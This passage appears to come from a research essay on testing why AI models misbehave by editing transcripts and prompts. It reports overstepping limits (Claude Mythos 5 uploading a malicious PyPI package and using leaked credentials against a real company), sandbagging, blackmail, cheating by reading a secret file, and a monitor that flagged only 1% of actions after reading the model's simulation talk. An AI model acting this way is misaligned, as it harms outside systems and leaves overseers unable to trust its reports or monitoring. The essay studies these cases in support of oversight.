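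The researchers replied that they had designed each edit to affect only confusion, and had not searched for edits that happened to work. They had developed the edits on R1 and then applied them unchanged to o3. They also conceded that they hadn't investigated o3 rigorously and should have discussed the other evidence.

Their reply answers the objection about searching, but the conclusion still doesn't follow. Suppose o3 sandbags only if it both wants deployment and can read the document as permission. As in the product a·b, clearing up the confusion would then stop the sandbagging completely, even though the desire for deployment contributed just as much. The edits show that confusion was necessary, but the overseer can't show that confusion explains nearly all of the behaviour by removing one factor, because that is a claim about how much each factor contributed.

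A better test would also keep the confusing wording but change the consequence to one that gives the model no reason to underperform, such as storing high-scoring results in a different folder. If o3 still underperformed, confusion would be enough to cause the behavior. If it stopped, the prospect of deployment must have played a part. The original edits can't cleanly separate these possibilities, because cutting the sentence about deployment and listing the consequences as removed could also make a model think less about deployment.

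### Attacks on systems that the model called simulated

In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find a secret on a simulated target. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that Mythos used to enter a real company's database.

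Mythos repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Anthropic at first took this at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed.

To test whether the stated belief affected Mythos's actions, Anthropic edited the transcript and let Mythos continue from there. One edit, made just before Mythos committed to the upload, added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine security certificates. The share of runs in which Mythos wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Anthropic then added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet. This stopped the upload by the planned route in every run, although in 22% of runs Mythos looked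 for a simulated way to do it.

Mythos's behaviour resembles the version of Model B with a step, where small changes do nothing and a large enough one changes the output completely. An overseer who tried only the certificates would have concluded that Mythos behaved the same whether or not its victims were real, while one who tried only the explicit statement would have concluded that it avoided harming real systems. Together, the two edits suggest that Mythos would carry on as long as it could still call the target a simulation.

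The same kind of evidence had a different effect on Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. Adding a registration record showing that the company was years old barely changed how often Opus acted against it (67%, compared with 69% without the record). Information about permission had a much larger effect. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to 0%.

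A third model stopped on its own when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. With a fictitious name instead, it never stopped. The real name therefore helped cause the model to stop, but the model would usually have continued despite it. An explanation of the original run alone would have identified the cause correctly but given investigators false reassurance about what the model would do next time.

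A contribution explanation would have been most useful for Mythos. Anthropic's edits all started from a transcript in which Mythos had already spent many steps pursuing its task, and those steps seem to have made it more likely to continue. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when placed immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when placed three turns earlier. The context also affected how it interpreted evidence. Other copies of Mythos, shown the results of its actions one at a time, classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. In the original transcript, Mythos clearly wrote that the systems were real after only 1% of its actions. Contribution scores measured against a fresh transcript might show how much the task and the model's own earlier steps each contributed to the upload.

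They might also help settle whether Mythos knew what it was doing. Anthropic used a natural-language autoencoder to look for signs of doubt. Mythos referred to a simulation in 234 actions, and in 44 of these the tool's descriptions indicated a real environment. Anthropic calls this evidence weak because the tool can invent things. Even an accurate description wouldn't show whether the doubt gave Mythos a reason against the upload that was then outweighed.

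### Natural and artificial edits

All these investigations depend on edits, and a model may react to an edit because it is odd. Macar and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern or an alternative to blackmail into chains of thought. These sentences were handwritten or came from other models or from the same model in a different context. The researchers compared them with sentences the model produced at the same point, which they obtained by resampling until one expressed the intended idea. The inserted sentences mostly changed the rate of blackmail very little, while the resampled ones had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail altogether.

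In the blackmail scenario, between 24% and 28% of artificial sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11% of natural ones. So an investigator who inserts a handwritten moral objection and sees no change in the model's output can't conclude that moral objections don't affect it.

Natural edits can test only thoughts that the model might have had. If a model never considers that a server might be real, resampling won't produce that thought. Artificial edits can also have very large effects. When Anthropic began the third model's reasoning with a statement that its target was real, the model stopped in every run.

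The position of an edit matters too. In another of Aditya and Gerson's tests, a model had to guess a secret number from unreliable clues but could cheat by reading the file that contained it. Kimi K2.5 cheated in 6 of 99 runs. When the researchers had the model continue from the first paragraph of reasoning in one of those six, it cheated in 25 of 29 runs. An investigator who edits only the step where the model cheats may therefore miss an earlier cause.

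### Edits that change more than one thing

The secret-number test also shows that an edit can change more than intended. Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 76.8% of runs when the prompt presented the task as a serious assessment and in 56.5% when it presented the task as a casual game. This suggests that higher stakes encouraged cheating. But in the casual version, the model more often treated the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which may also encourage cheating. That would partly offset the effect of the stakes, which is probably larger than the 20-point difference between the two versions.

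An edit may also fail to change what it was meant to change. In the sandbagging test, the researchers added a sentence saying they wanted an accurate picture of the model's maximum ability. R1 still sandbagged in 34.9% of runs. Its reasoning often mentioned the new sentence and then argued that the document about deployment mattered more. An investigator who hadn't read the reasoning might have decided that confusion had little to do with the sandbagging.

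The choice of scenario can bias the result before anyone makes an edit. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a researcher who builds a scenario with a threat to the model, sees no misbehaviour, and adjusts the scenario until the model misbehaves. When the researcher then removes the threat, misbehaviour drops. This drop doesn't establish self-preservation, because the researcher had tuned every detail to work with the threat in place, so almost any change would have made misbehaviour less likely. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tuned their scenarios on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models.

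They then compared six factors that should matter to a model pursuing a goal, such as whether misbehaving would achieve anything, with six that should not, such as the date. The two groups explained the models' behaviour about equally well. An investigator who finds that removing a threat reduces blackmail should therefore also try changes that have nothing to do with survival. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which removing one instruction cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. The instruction told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals.

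### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness makes every edit harder to interpret. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* advises investigators to build realistic settings that don't make models suspect a test. Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that works out what a test is measuring from one that only notices its surroundings seem artificial. Only the first can deliberately adjust its behaviour to get a good result. In the investment case, Kimi behaved almost identically whether or not it wrote that it might be in a test. This is mildly reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without writing it down, so the runs where Kimi didn't mention a test may include some where it recognised one.

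Anthropic faced a harder version of the problem when it rebuilt the Mythos incident as a simulation. Mythos took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after saying that the environment was fake, which it was. The rates therefore can't measure how often the models would mistake the real internet for a fake environment.

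An investigator with access to a model's internals can suppress the activity that accompanies the model's recognition that it is being tested, then see whether it behaves worse. This is an ablation, so it needs a control in which the investigator suppresses unrelated activity of similar strength. The ablation can miss the effect of this recognition if the model has a second reason to behave well, such as expecting a human to review its work.

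### Reasoning that is not written down

Most of these investigations began with someone reading the chain of thought. Nobody would have thought to replace R1's earlier instance with an employee if R1 hadn't written sentences such as "We are the same model, so we must be consistent". *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that even a monitor that could answer any yes-or-no question about a model would be no substitute for the chain of thought, because investigators need to read it to know what to ask.

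Models already do some things without explaining them. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents in 400 scenarios and found some covert actions with no sign of scheming in the reasoning. Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In the PyPI incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos's actions because it read the talk of a simulation in the reasoning and concluded that nothing was wrong. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

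If models stop writing down their reasons, investigators can still edit prompts and count the results, but they will have to guess which edits to try. Contribution scores could improve those guesses. In R1's case, the note from the earlier instance ended with "I hope you understand why I did this", and deleting that line made R1 much more honest. With a score for each part of the prompt, investigators might have found the line without R1's reasoning, and could then have tested it with a single edit.

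*If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a test of whether investigators can tell deliberate misbehavior from a mistake. Two models are each supposed to repay a friend, but send $500 to someone else whose address differs from the friend's by one letter. The first does so deliberately, following a secret instruction. The second is honest, but the researchers have edited its transcript to replace the right address with the wrong one throughout. The investigators have to write a report that would convince an independent judge of the first model's guilt without also convicting the second.
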